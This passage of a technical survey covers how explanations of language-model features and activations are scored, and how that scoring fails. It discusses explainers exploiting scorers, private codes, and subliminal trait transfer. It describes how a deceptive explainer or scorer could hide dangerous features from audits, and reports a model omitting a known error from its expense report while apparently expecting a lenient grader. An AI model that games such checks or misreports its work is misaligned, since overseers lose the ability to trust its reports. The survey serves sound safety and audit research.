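| Output score | 69.3 | 70.0 | 76.0 |

The trained explainer's labels beat the default labels by 24.5 points on the measure closest to the reward and by 6.7 points on the output score, the measure furthest from it. The two scales differ, so the smaller lead is hard to interpret, but some of the gain carried over to an effect that training never rewarded. The lead over GPT-5's labels on the output score is less certain (p = 0.058), and in one layer of Gemma 2 27B the GPT-5 and Claude labels did better on this measure.

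The best evidence of real improvement is a test with human annotators. Three annotators each read labels for 50 features and chose which of two similar texts would activate the feature. They averaged 43.7 correct answers with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default labels. Guessing would average 25. The lead over Claude is small given only three annotators, but the lead over the default labels is large, and labels that merely exploited the training procedure would not have helped people this much.

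Raising one score may also lower another. In a test on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the researchers trained explainers with two, six and ten candidate labels per feature. Generative accuracy rose with the number of candidates, while the output score fell. The paper describes this as a trade-off between maximum activation and broader meaning. Stronger selection is likely to have this effect when the reward measures only part of what makes a label good. However, the output score varied by about two points between random seeds in another layer, so a small decline could be noise.

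The reward is the highest activation over four texts, so it does not penalise a label for naming only one of a feature's triggers, and it penalises a label only slightly for adding several doubtful ones if one of them works. The label for the Dart feature names the language, a library, a file, a class and two other concepts. All of these may be accurate, but the reward would have been nearly the same if some were padding.

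The paper tests for vagueness by comparing the labels of features whose directions are very different. Only 3.7% of these pairs had unusually similar labels, compared with 15.9% with Neuronpedia's default labels. The test wouldn't detect padding, because a long list of specifics makes a label more distinctive even if they are wrong.

### Natural-language autoencoders

Transluce and *SAEExplainer* both label one feature at a time. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation vector, and its scorer trains alongside its explainer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs at Anthropic for three Claude models. A verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation $\hat h$. The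 score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation $\bar h$. The verbalizer and reconstructor first learn from summaries of the input text that Claude writes, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor is trained to reconstruct activations from them. This raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the text is readable or true.

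Several measures outside this reward also improved. On five tests with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation, descriptions became more informative during training for all three models. Some gains were small, such as the rise in the classification score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 83% to 86%. Further support came from a causal test in which the researchers edited the description of an activation at the end of a line of verse, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words to match. They used the reconstructor to turn that edit into a change in the model's activation, and the next line switched to the new rhyme in roughly half of attempts. Torrielli and colleagues also used verbalizers of this kind in their tests on models with secret words, and the verbalizers needed no retraining on those models.

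Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily over training. False claims about the input were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. Human evaluation was limited. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand to check an automatic grader, and they judged whether each description mentioned being tested, not its quality.

These findings fit an objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Šekrst and Geld argue there that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and a text can do that without describing the activation correctly. Similarly, a librarian can use a shelf mark to fetch the right book without learning anything about its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system that Chalnev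 built independently. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at classifying the same activations.

### Descriptions reworded before reconstruction

If the verbalizer hides information in its choice or order of words, rewording a description should destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by altering descriptions and measuring the change in FVE. Paraphrasing, shuffling the points and translating into French caused only small drops in FVE, and these didn't grow during training. Shortening the text to two or three sentences, or rewriting it to remove contradictions, caused large drops that may have grown later in training.

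They conclude that there is little evidence of hidden messages, since the last two changes remove content as well as wording. This is good evidence against codes that depend on particular words or their order, but it doesn't exclude a code made of false statements. If the verbalizer mentions a king who doesn't appear in the text, a French translation will mention the same king, and the reconstructor can still use him as a signal. The large drop after removing contradictions is compatible with such a code, because some of the contradictory claims were presumably false.

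In early experiments that skipped the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The reconstructor was getting information from text that people couldn't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would produce hidden codes in the ordinary runs too, though they haven't seen this happen.

### An autoencoder that starts from false statements

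A 2026 experiment from MATS, a research training programme, tested how much reconstruction depends on truth. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with Anthropic's code. One started from Claude's normal summaries. For the other, Claude wrote statements that were related to the text but false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in 1,000 descriptions against the input text:

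| Starting statements | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two systems reconstruct almost equally well, although one has about ten times as many true claims. Reinforcement learning also made the normal system less truthful while raising its score. (The judge could compare claims only with the text, so a claim marked false might still describe something in the activation.)

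Training was good at removing padding. When Claude ended every starting summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Because the sentence never changed, it used up part of the 150-token limit without carrying any information about the activation. A false claim that varies with the input can carry information, so training won't necessarily remove it.

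Much of the score may come from the few parts that are true. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which is about that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor learned to decode. The experiment used a small model and one-fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to Claude. For Opus 4.6, the corresponding rates were 64% for claims about themes and 24% for claims about details, and the FVE was lower, at 0.61.

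### A reconstructor that never saw the explainer's text

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a held-out scorer to find codes made of false claims. The method changes one claim in a description and measures how much the reconstruction suffers:

$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $z$ is the description, $z_{\neg c}$ is the same text with claim $c$ replaced by a false alternative (or by another value if $c$ was already false), and $\tilde r$ is reconstruction quality on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The claim is "grounded" if replacing it lowers $\tilde r$ by more than a threshold. A grounded but false claim is suspect, because the reconstructor relies on it for something other than its meaning.

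Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes built from templates, so it was known whether each claim was true. In an invented example, a merchant sells salt in the north, but the verbalizer writes "silk", and the reconstructor has learned that "silk" goes with northern markets. Changing "silk" to "wool" makes the reconstruction worse, even though both words are false. An independent reconstructor, trained without any of this verbalizer's output, wouldn't have learned the convention, so the change would make little difference to it.

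All five runs with standard training developed such codes. The share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 with the original reconstructor to 0.08–0.23 with an independent one. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't just because the independent reconstructor was less accurate overall. One code used a detail from text the subject model hadn't yet processed, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

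Dingeto found that descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen reconstructed activations well, at 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims in them were grounded. The true share is probably higher, since the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing the descriptions left the score intact, while masking their content words destroyed it. This suggests that the score depends on the general subject and that most of the details are invented. Reconstruction scores can therefore be high even when the explainer isn't using a private code.

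Rewarding the verbalizer directly for grounded clauses raised the reward, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted. Dingeto proposes training the subject model so that simple classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations. This removed the codes in the artificial scenes, but in Pythia-160M, a real but very small model, new verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its evidence for private codes comes entirely from artificial text.

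### Telling improvement, exploitation and private codes apart

Optimisation can raise a score because the explanations got better, because the explainer found errors the scorer already had, or because the two developed a convention of their own. These predict different results on further tests:

| Test | Real improvement | Exploiting the scorer's errors | Private code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scorer, fresh passages | gain remains | gain remains | gain remains |
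| Held-out scorer | gain remains | gain shrinks, unless the errors are shared | gain mostly disappears |
| Paraphrase | gain remains | may remain | disappears only if the code is in the wording |
| Checking claims for truth | more true claims | little or no change | reconstruction depends on false claims |
| People using the explanations | they do better | little or no change | little or no change |

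A held-out scorer is the most useful of these tests when the original scorer was trained with the explainer, as in an NLA. The test is less conclusive when both scorers come from the same base model, because the new scorer may share the original's hidden associations. Human scorers avoid this problem, but they need a task with a right answer, such as choosing between two texts in *SAEExplainer*.

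Training or selecting explainers to raise their score has led to real improvement, exploitation of the score, and private codes. *SAEExplainer*'s labels improved people's predictions. Dingeto's grounding reward produced clear exploitation, and *SAEExplainer* may show a milder case, since its generative accuracy rose while its output score fell. Private codes appeared in Dingeto's artificial scenes. The garbled text in Anthropic's early runs is probably another example, but confirming this would require a test with an independent reconstructor. For Anthropic's finished NLAs, the paraphrase tests are evidence against a code in the wording, but they don't show whether the reconstructor relies on false claims. On average, deleting false claims hurt reconstruction less than deleting true ones, and false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. An independent reconstructor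 could show whether those related claims help because they convey the right subject or because the explainer and reconstructor have given them a private meaning.

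## Explainers and scorers that share biases or hidden signals

The explainer and the scorer are often the same model, as GPT-4 was in OpenAI's original method. A scorer might give higher scores to labels written by models from its own family. The labels might also carry information that the scorer can use but other readers would miss, either by accident or because the two models are cooperating.

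### How much judges favour their own family

Language models often grade other models' answers. A judge that gives its own answers the highest marks may be biased, or it may simply write the best answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two by having people mark the same answers. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. All nine then marked the answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and factual correctness. Three trained people also marked each answer. The researchers fitted this regression:

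$$\tilde S_{idmj}=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_j S_{idm}+\gamma_j\,\mathbb{1}[m=j]+\lambda_{F(j)}\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq j,\;F(m)=F(j)]+\eta_d+\epsilon_{idmj}$$

Here $\tilde S_{idmj}$ is the mark that judge $j$ gives to model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ on quality $d$, and $S_{idm}$ is the average human mark for that answer. The term $\delta_j$ adjusts for the judge's leniency, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely the judge follows the human marks. The self-bias $\gamma_j$ is the extra credit that a judge gives its own answers over others that people rated equally good. The family-bias $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is the extra credit it gives other models in its family $F(j)$. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for each quality, and random error.

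If we ignore the other terms, a judge with $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.25$ gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own when people rate both at 0.5.

The real biases were much smaller. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Most average marks fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so the self-bias, which the paper puts at around 0.02, could determine whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o scored higher.

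These estimates depend on the human marks, because any real quality that the judge detected and people missed would count as bias. The three raters agreed completely 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.28. The main results held when marks from a separate model family replaced the human ones, and when the regression controlled for answer length. All nine judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the bias may be different in current models.

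### Why favouritism matters less when a scorer predicts activations

A judge grades explanations itself, so any preference it has directly affects the score. In simulation and detection, the scorer makes predictions and software compares them with recorded activations, which the scorer's preference for a label doesn't change.

A preference could still make the scorer more likely to answer yes. Suppose a detection test has 50 positives and 20 negatives. An impartial scorer accepts 40 of the positives and rejects 16 of the negatives. A scorer that favours the label accepts 45 positives but rejects only 14 negatives. Balanced accuracy is 0.80 for both, while plain accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84 and F1 from 0.85 to 0.89. Favouring the label can therefore raise some detection scores, but balanced accuracy stays the same when the rate of yes answers rises equally among positives and negatives.

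Checking predictions against data does not protect against an explainer and scorer interpreting the same words in the same way. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that models with similar architecture or training data may evaluate text similarly. For example, an explainer might write "formal tone" for a feature that fires on legal boilerplate. A related scorer may also associate "formal tone" mainly with contracts, and so predict the activations well, while a person might expect the feature to fire on wedding invitations. The score would then overstate how much others can learn from the label, even though the scorer's predictions were accurate and involved no favouritism.

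### Subliminal learning

Related models can also share associations that no reader would guess. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Their main experiment worked like this:

1. Tell a model (the teacher) in its system prompt that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
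2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the original model (the student) on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Traits also passed through code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning. Teachers fine-tuned to behave badly across many situations also passed that behavior on through numbers.

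*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the central result but found almost no effect in Ministral. The effect also extends beyond simple preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. In their strongest setup, the student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

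Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the two models starting from the same weights $\theta_0$. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that training gave the teacher the weights $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction of the change and $\varepsilon$ is small. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one training step to bring its output on some text $x$ closer to the teacher's. With squared error and step size $\eta$, its weights change by

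$$\delta=\eta J^\top\big(f_{\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\big)\approx\eta\varepsilon\,J^\top J\Delta,\qquad \Delta^\top\delta\approx\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the output of a model with weights $\theta$, and $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The last expression can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher along $\Delta$, whatever the text is about. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards the weights that make the teacher prefer owls. This argument doesn't apply if the student starts from different weights.

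### Whether the models need a common base

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later studies found that transfer between different base models is possible, though usually much weaker.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model that favored cats write a million number sequences, then trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named cats in only a few percent of its answers, but it had never done so in 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting only once.

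Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, who had learned from unbiased numbers, and counted how many gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
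|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the last two rows are far above chance. But most of these models are tiny by current standards, with 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged their general language ability. A shared base also gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its sampled numbers. So a shared base helps greatly in the original setup but isn't strictly required.

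Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for the difference. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Adding such a vector to OLMo made it better at predicting numbers from an OLMo teacher with the same trait, but worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher. The vectors also helped between two versions of OLMo 3, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. A scorer is therefore not independent of the explainer if the two are different fine-tuned versions of the same model.

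Ordinary prose can pass preferences between model families more easily than numbers can, but some of that effect comes from clues in the text. Feng and colleagues re-examined filtered answers from a teacher model told to love Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". Gemini, as a second judge, rejected about half of the sampled answers with such words and only 2% of the others. When Gemini filtered a newly generated dataset, student models trained on it named Catholicism about half as often.

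### From training data to a short label

The students' weights changed as they trained on thousands of examples, whereas a scorer's weights stay fixed and it reads a single feature label, often under 20 words long. These experiments show that a model's text can contain information that a related model responds to and people don't notice. None of them tested feature labels, so the claim that an ordinary label could do the same is an inference.

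Experiments with prompts come closer to explanation scoring because they don't train the model that reads the text. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, found that some tokens are linked inside a model, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) measures such links by telling a small Llama model that it loves a certain number and then asking for its favourite animal. Instruction tuning had created the link for owls, eagles and wolves, but cats, dogs and elephants showed no link before or after tuning. A few characters in a prompt can therefore influence an answer through an association that makes no sense to a human reader, though even two versions of the same model may not share that association.

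An association would raise a simulation score only if it helped the scorer predict which tokens activate the feature, and a general preference for owls wouldn't do that. If a label happened to contain a useful association, selecting labels by score would favour it.

Subliminal learning can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without it, against 8.9% for the untrained model. A hidden signal that works with one scoring prompt might therefore not work with another. They attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Feng and colleagues dispute this because they also got strong transfer from ordinary fine-tuning with 500,000 examples.

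A text can contain hidden information even if training a student model on it has no apparent effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's system prompt from the data, even when the data hardly changed the student's behaviour.

### Rescoring labels with an unrelated model

Models might also exploit the scorer on purpose. In April 2025, Lermen and colleagues at Apart Research, an AI safety research group, reported that language models had produced misleading feature labels that still scored highly and got past an overseer.

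Deliberate collusion, accidental associations and the private codes that can arise from joint training would all tend to make a score depend on which model reads the label. One test is therefore to score the same labels on the same passages with an unrelated model. A lower score could simply mean that the second scorer is worse at the task, so the test should include labels that people wrote. Here is an invented result:

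| Labels written by | Related scorer | Unrelated scorer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explainer | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| People | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

The unrelated scorer does 0.06 worse on the human labels, an estimate of how much weaker it is in general. The remaining 0.08 of the 0.14 gap is an advantage specific to the explainer and the related scorer. That advantage could come from a shared reading of phrases such as "formal tone" rather than from a hidden signal.

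Without human labels, two explainers can each score both sets of labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* already has Qwen and Mistral test each other's labels. If each also tested its own, the results would show whether the models do better on their own labels than expected from their general strength as scorers. This would measure only their combined advantage, so it couldn't show which model benefits more.

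An unrelated scorer is hard to find because models from different companies share much of their training text, and one company may have built on another's open weights or trained on another model's outputs. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several families when human marks aren't available. Such a panel makes sense here too, because a private signal is less likely to work on every judge than on a single one.

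### Rewording the label before scoring

A second test is to paraphrase the explanation and score it again with the same scorer. If the score depends on a signal in the exact wording, a faithful paraphrase should lower it. But a paraphrase that changes the meaning can also lower the score.

Suppose a feature fires on 16 of 10,000 tokens, all of them the word "bank" in descriptions of rivers. The explainer's label is "'bank' in passages about rivers". Following it, the simulator predicts activity on 25 tokens, which include all 16 correct ones and nine uses of "bank" in stories about money that also mention a river. For a rare feature that is either on or off, when the simulator finds every active token, the correlation is close to the square root of precision:

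$$r\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{16}{25}}=0.80$$

Another model rewords the label as "places where land meets water". The simulator now also predicts activity on "shore", "coast" and "beach", and marks 79 tokens in total:

$$r\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{16}{79}}=0.45$$

The score has fallen from 0.80 to 0.45 because the new label is less precise, with no hidden signal involved. Paraphrasers should therefore leave quoted words such as "bank" unchanged, which protects the meaning but would also preserve any signal in those words.

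An unrelated scorer can help to explain a fall like this one. Suppose the related scorer goes from 0.80 to 0.45 and scores 0.76 on a set of human-written labels. These are three possible results for the unrelated scorer:

| Original label | Reworded label | Human-written labels | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.75 | The rewording lost information that both scorers had used |
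| 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.75 | The original wording helped only the related scorer |
| 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.45 | The rewording lost information, and the unrelated scorer is weak |

The second row is the suspicious one, but it could have an innocent cause. The original label might use a technical term that only the related scorer can interpret, and the paraphrase might be too vague for either scorer. Someone who knows the term could test this by replacing the label with a precise definition. If the related scorer still does well, it was probably using the term's ordinary meaning.

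A score's fall after rewording is also easier to interpret when the usual fall is known. If ordinary labels lose 0.08 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06, a loss of 0.35 is 4.5 standard deviations above the average. The usual loss probably depends on the test, since van der Ben and colleagues found that wording affected fuzzing far more than simulation. Both versions of a label need to be scored on the same passages, because drawing new passages can by itself change a simulation score by more than 0.35. Among thousands of labels, a few will lose a lot for ordinary reasons, so a consistent difference between explainers across many labels is better evidence than one large loss.

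The paraphraser shouldn't be related to the scorer. Gisler and colleagues asked versions of GPT-4.1 nano, each with a favourite animal, to paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. After a judge removed unfaithful paraphrases, they trained each student, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the rest. Students of the paraphraser that favoured dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral paraphraser. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and wasn't significant for owls. The dolphin preference passed on almost as strongly (18.1 points) when the sentences insulted dolphins.

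This result shows that a model can leave its own traces in text while preserving the meaning, so a related paraphraser could remove one signal and add another. The result again came from training, so it doesn't show that a single paraphrased label would carry a signal. Rewording also can't remove a code made of false statements.

### What people can notice by reading

People can notice some faint clues to a topic, as well as gibberish and obvious mistakes. Feng and colleagues report that people and language-model judges can often identify the hidden preference in filtered prose.

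Reading the text is less useful when a signal has no visible connection to what it means. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, say that standard data auditing wouldn't catch such a signal. Gisler and colleagues looked for words that the biased paraphrasers used unusually often. One candidate was "wave", which appeared five times in the dolphin-loving paraphraser's output and once in the neutral paraphrases. But each use fitted its sentence, as in an explanation of the frequency of sound, and four extra uses in 10,000 paraphrases were too few to matter.

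Asking people to use a label is more informative than asking whether it looks sensible. They can take the same detection test as the scorer, on the same passages. If a scorer related to the explainer gets a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and people get 0.60, the scorer's accuracy may depend on something other than the label's plain meaning. Careless answers could also cause the gap, so the test should include labels known to be good. If people score 0.82 on those and 0.60 on the explainer's labels, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. People may still lack specialist knowledge, which the researchers can check by defining unfamiliar terms and repeating the test.

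## What a score shows when a model may be deceptive

An audit for deception looks inside a model for plans or knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Auditors who use feature labels for this have to trust both the language model that wrote each label and the one that scored it. The conclusion a high score supports depends on which of the models could be deceptive.

### Which models have to be honest

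An auditor would want to know, for example, about a feature that fires on code for switching off an activity log, since a model that hides its actions might use that feature.

If only the subject model is suspect, a high score still means that the label predicts the feature's activations on the test passages. The subject model neither writes the label nor makes the predictions, and software reads its activations directly. But the auditor has to assume that the feature responds to the same things in the test as in the situation of concern. Test passages usually come from ordinary web text, while a model might deceive people only in the middle of a long task with access to tools. The score also does not show whether the feature affects what the model does, which is why causal tests of neuron labels matter.

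If the explainer is suspect but the scorer is honest, the score still shows that a plain reading of the label helps predict the activations, provided the scorer isn't relying on cues or its own knowledge. But a dishonest explainer can give a true label that leaves out the part that matters, such as "code about log files". Random negatives would rarely expose the omission. If one passage in 1,000 contains other code about log files, a detection test with 20 negatives has about a 2% chance of including one.

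The auditor therefore has to assume that the test includes passages where a misleading label would fail. An explainer with information about how the software picks passages could write misleading labels that fail only on passages the test leaves out.

If the explainer and the scorer are both suspect, the score shows only that the scorer's answers match the recorded activations. A person who reads the label might predict something different, because the two models may share a signal that people miss. A dishonest scorer can also hide an accurate label by deliberately predicting badly from it. Suppose the software collects 20 labels for each feature and keeps the one with the highest score. The scorer can make poor predictions from the accurate label, "code that turns off logging", and good ones from a vaguer label, so the auditor never sees the accurate one. Rescoring the surviving label with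 a trusted model probably wouldn't reveal this, because the vague label passes an ordinary test. The auditor would have to rescore the discarded labels as well.

If one model fills several roles, any suspicion about it applies to all of them. Verbalizers are often copies of the subject model, and *SAEExplainer* uses a version of the model whose features it labels. A copy retrained to write descriptions won't necessarily inherit the original's aims, but an auditor who suspects the original can't assume the copy is honest.

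### Claude's part in audits of Claude

Anthropic uses its own models at several steps of its published audits. In the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes a larger process built around a natural-language autoencoder (NLA):

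1. Monitoring software flags transcripts of concerning behaviour.
2. The NLA's verbalizer describes the model's activations at each token.
3. An investigator based on Claude looks for descriptions that conflict with the model's stated reasoning, or that contain more than the model expressed.
4. Claude groups the findings into themes, and people review the result.

In one transcript, Opus 5 was checking expense claims when it found that two overlapping rules would make it count a receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap, but its final report didn't mention the overlap. The NLA's descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt didn't mention a grader.

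The verbalizer can't have copied the grader from the prompt. It could still have supplied the idea from its own knowledge, since a language model might well associate an artificial-looking office task with grading. One way to check would be to give Claude only the transcript and ask what the model was probably thinking. If Claude also suggested a grader, the NLA would have added little. (The activations came from an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, so the released model may differ somewhat.)

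*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the previous Opus model's card, objects that the evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Human review only partly answers this, because reviewers can reject a finding that looks wrong but are unlikely to notice one that the investigator left out. If Claude models in general were deceptive, this audit would depend on suspect models at nearly every step before the human review.

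### Five false labels among 100,000

Suppose an SAE has 100,000 features, and five of them have false labels that conceal something dangerous. If the other labels average 0.75 and the five false ones score 0, the false labels lower the overall average by

$$\frac{5\times 0.75}{100{,}000}\approx 0.00004$$

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average has a standard error of about 0.0006, roughly 17 times this drop. Labels written to deceive would probably score well, so they might not lower the average at all.

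Checking labels at random doesn't help much either. The chance that a random sample of $n$ labels contains at least one of the five is

$$1-\frac{\binom{99{,}995}{n}}{\binom{100{,}000}{n}}\approx 1-\Big(1-\frac{n}{100{,}000}\Big)^5$$

For 1,000 labels, this chance is 4.9%. Raising it to 50% takes about 13,000 checks, and raising it to 95% takes about 45,000, or 750 hours at one minute per check.

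These numbers assume that reviewers always recognise a false label. If they recognise only half of them, they need about 90,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewers also lose time when they mistake good labels for false ones. If 1% of the good labels look false, 45,000 checks produce about 450 false alarms and, on average, between two and three real discoveries.

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose an auditor initially sees a 10% chance that an SAE has five such labels and a 90% chance that it has none. If 1,000 flawless checks find nothing, the 10% should fall only to 9.6%, and after 45,000 it should fall to about 0.6%.

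### Choosing labels by risk or by effect

Auditors can improve these odds by checking the features that matter most. If each of the five false labels independently has a chance $h$ of being among the 1,000 the auditor picks, the auditor finds at least one with probability $1-(1-h)^5$. When the auditor picks at random, $h$ is 1%. If a better method raises $h$ to 20%, the chance of finding at least one false label is 67%. If it raises $h$ to 45%, that chance is 95%, about the same as from checking 45,000 labels at random.

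The easiest method is to look for worrying labels. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of another Anthropic system card, an automated process flagged transcripts where features reached their 99th percentile of activation. One feature, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", fired as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. This method is sensible if the labels are honest, but the auditor is supposed to be checking those labels. If a dishonest explainer had labelled the feature "file operations", a search for guilt or deception would have missed it.

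Choosing features by their effect on behaviour avoids this problem. For example, an auditor can remove or amplify each feature while the model decides whether to report its own mistake, then rank the features by how much the decision changes. A false label can't hide a feature from this ranking, because the ranking doesn't use labels.

An auditor can learn more by asking whether a label explains the effect of removing the feature, as well as whether it predicts the feature's activations. If removing the "code about log files" feature makes the model admit an action it would otherwise have concealed, the label is incomplete.

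This method also has limitations. A feature that matters only after a rare trigger will have no effect on tasks without the trigger. Removing one feature may also change nothing if other features have the same effect. And the five chances may not be independent, because false labels that serve the same purpose may all appear in the ranking or all be absent.

### Anthropic's counterfactual experiments

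Even an accurate label is useful in an audit only if it tells the auditor something that the model's visible behaviour doesn't. In the experiments of Karvonen and colleagues, neither SAE labels nor two kinds of verbalizer helped a predictor that already had the transcript. They built the test with an automated process called CHIVE:

1. Collect 30 responses from the subject model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
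2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviour, such as a strange coding mistake.
3. Have it edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways and measure how often the behaviour then occurs.
4. Have a judge check how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

The predictor then judged claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims were still plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

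A predictor with a tool could use it up to five times per claim. With the SAE, for example, each use returned the 15 most active features and their labels at up to 32 token positions. These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, where guessing gets 0.5:

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
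| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Two of the tools made Gemini significantly worse. Allowing Opus more tool use or more token positions made no detectable difference, nor did an overnight run in which another Claude model tried to improve the prompts. The tools didn't help with a second subject model, Qwen3-8B, either.

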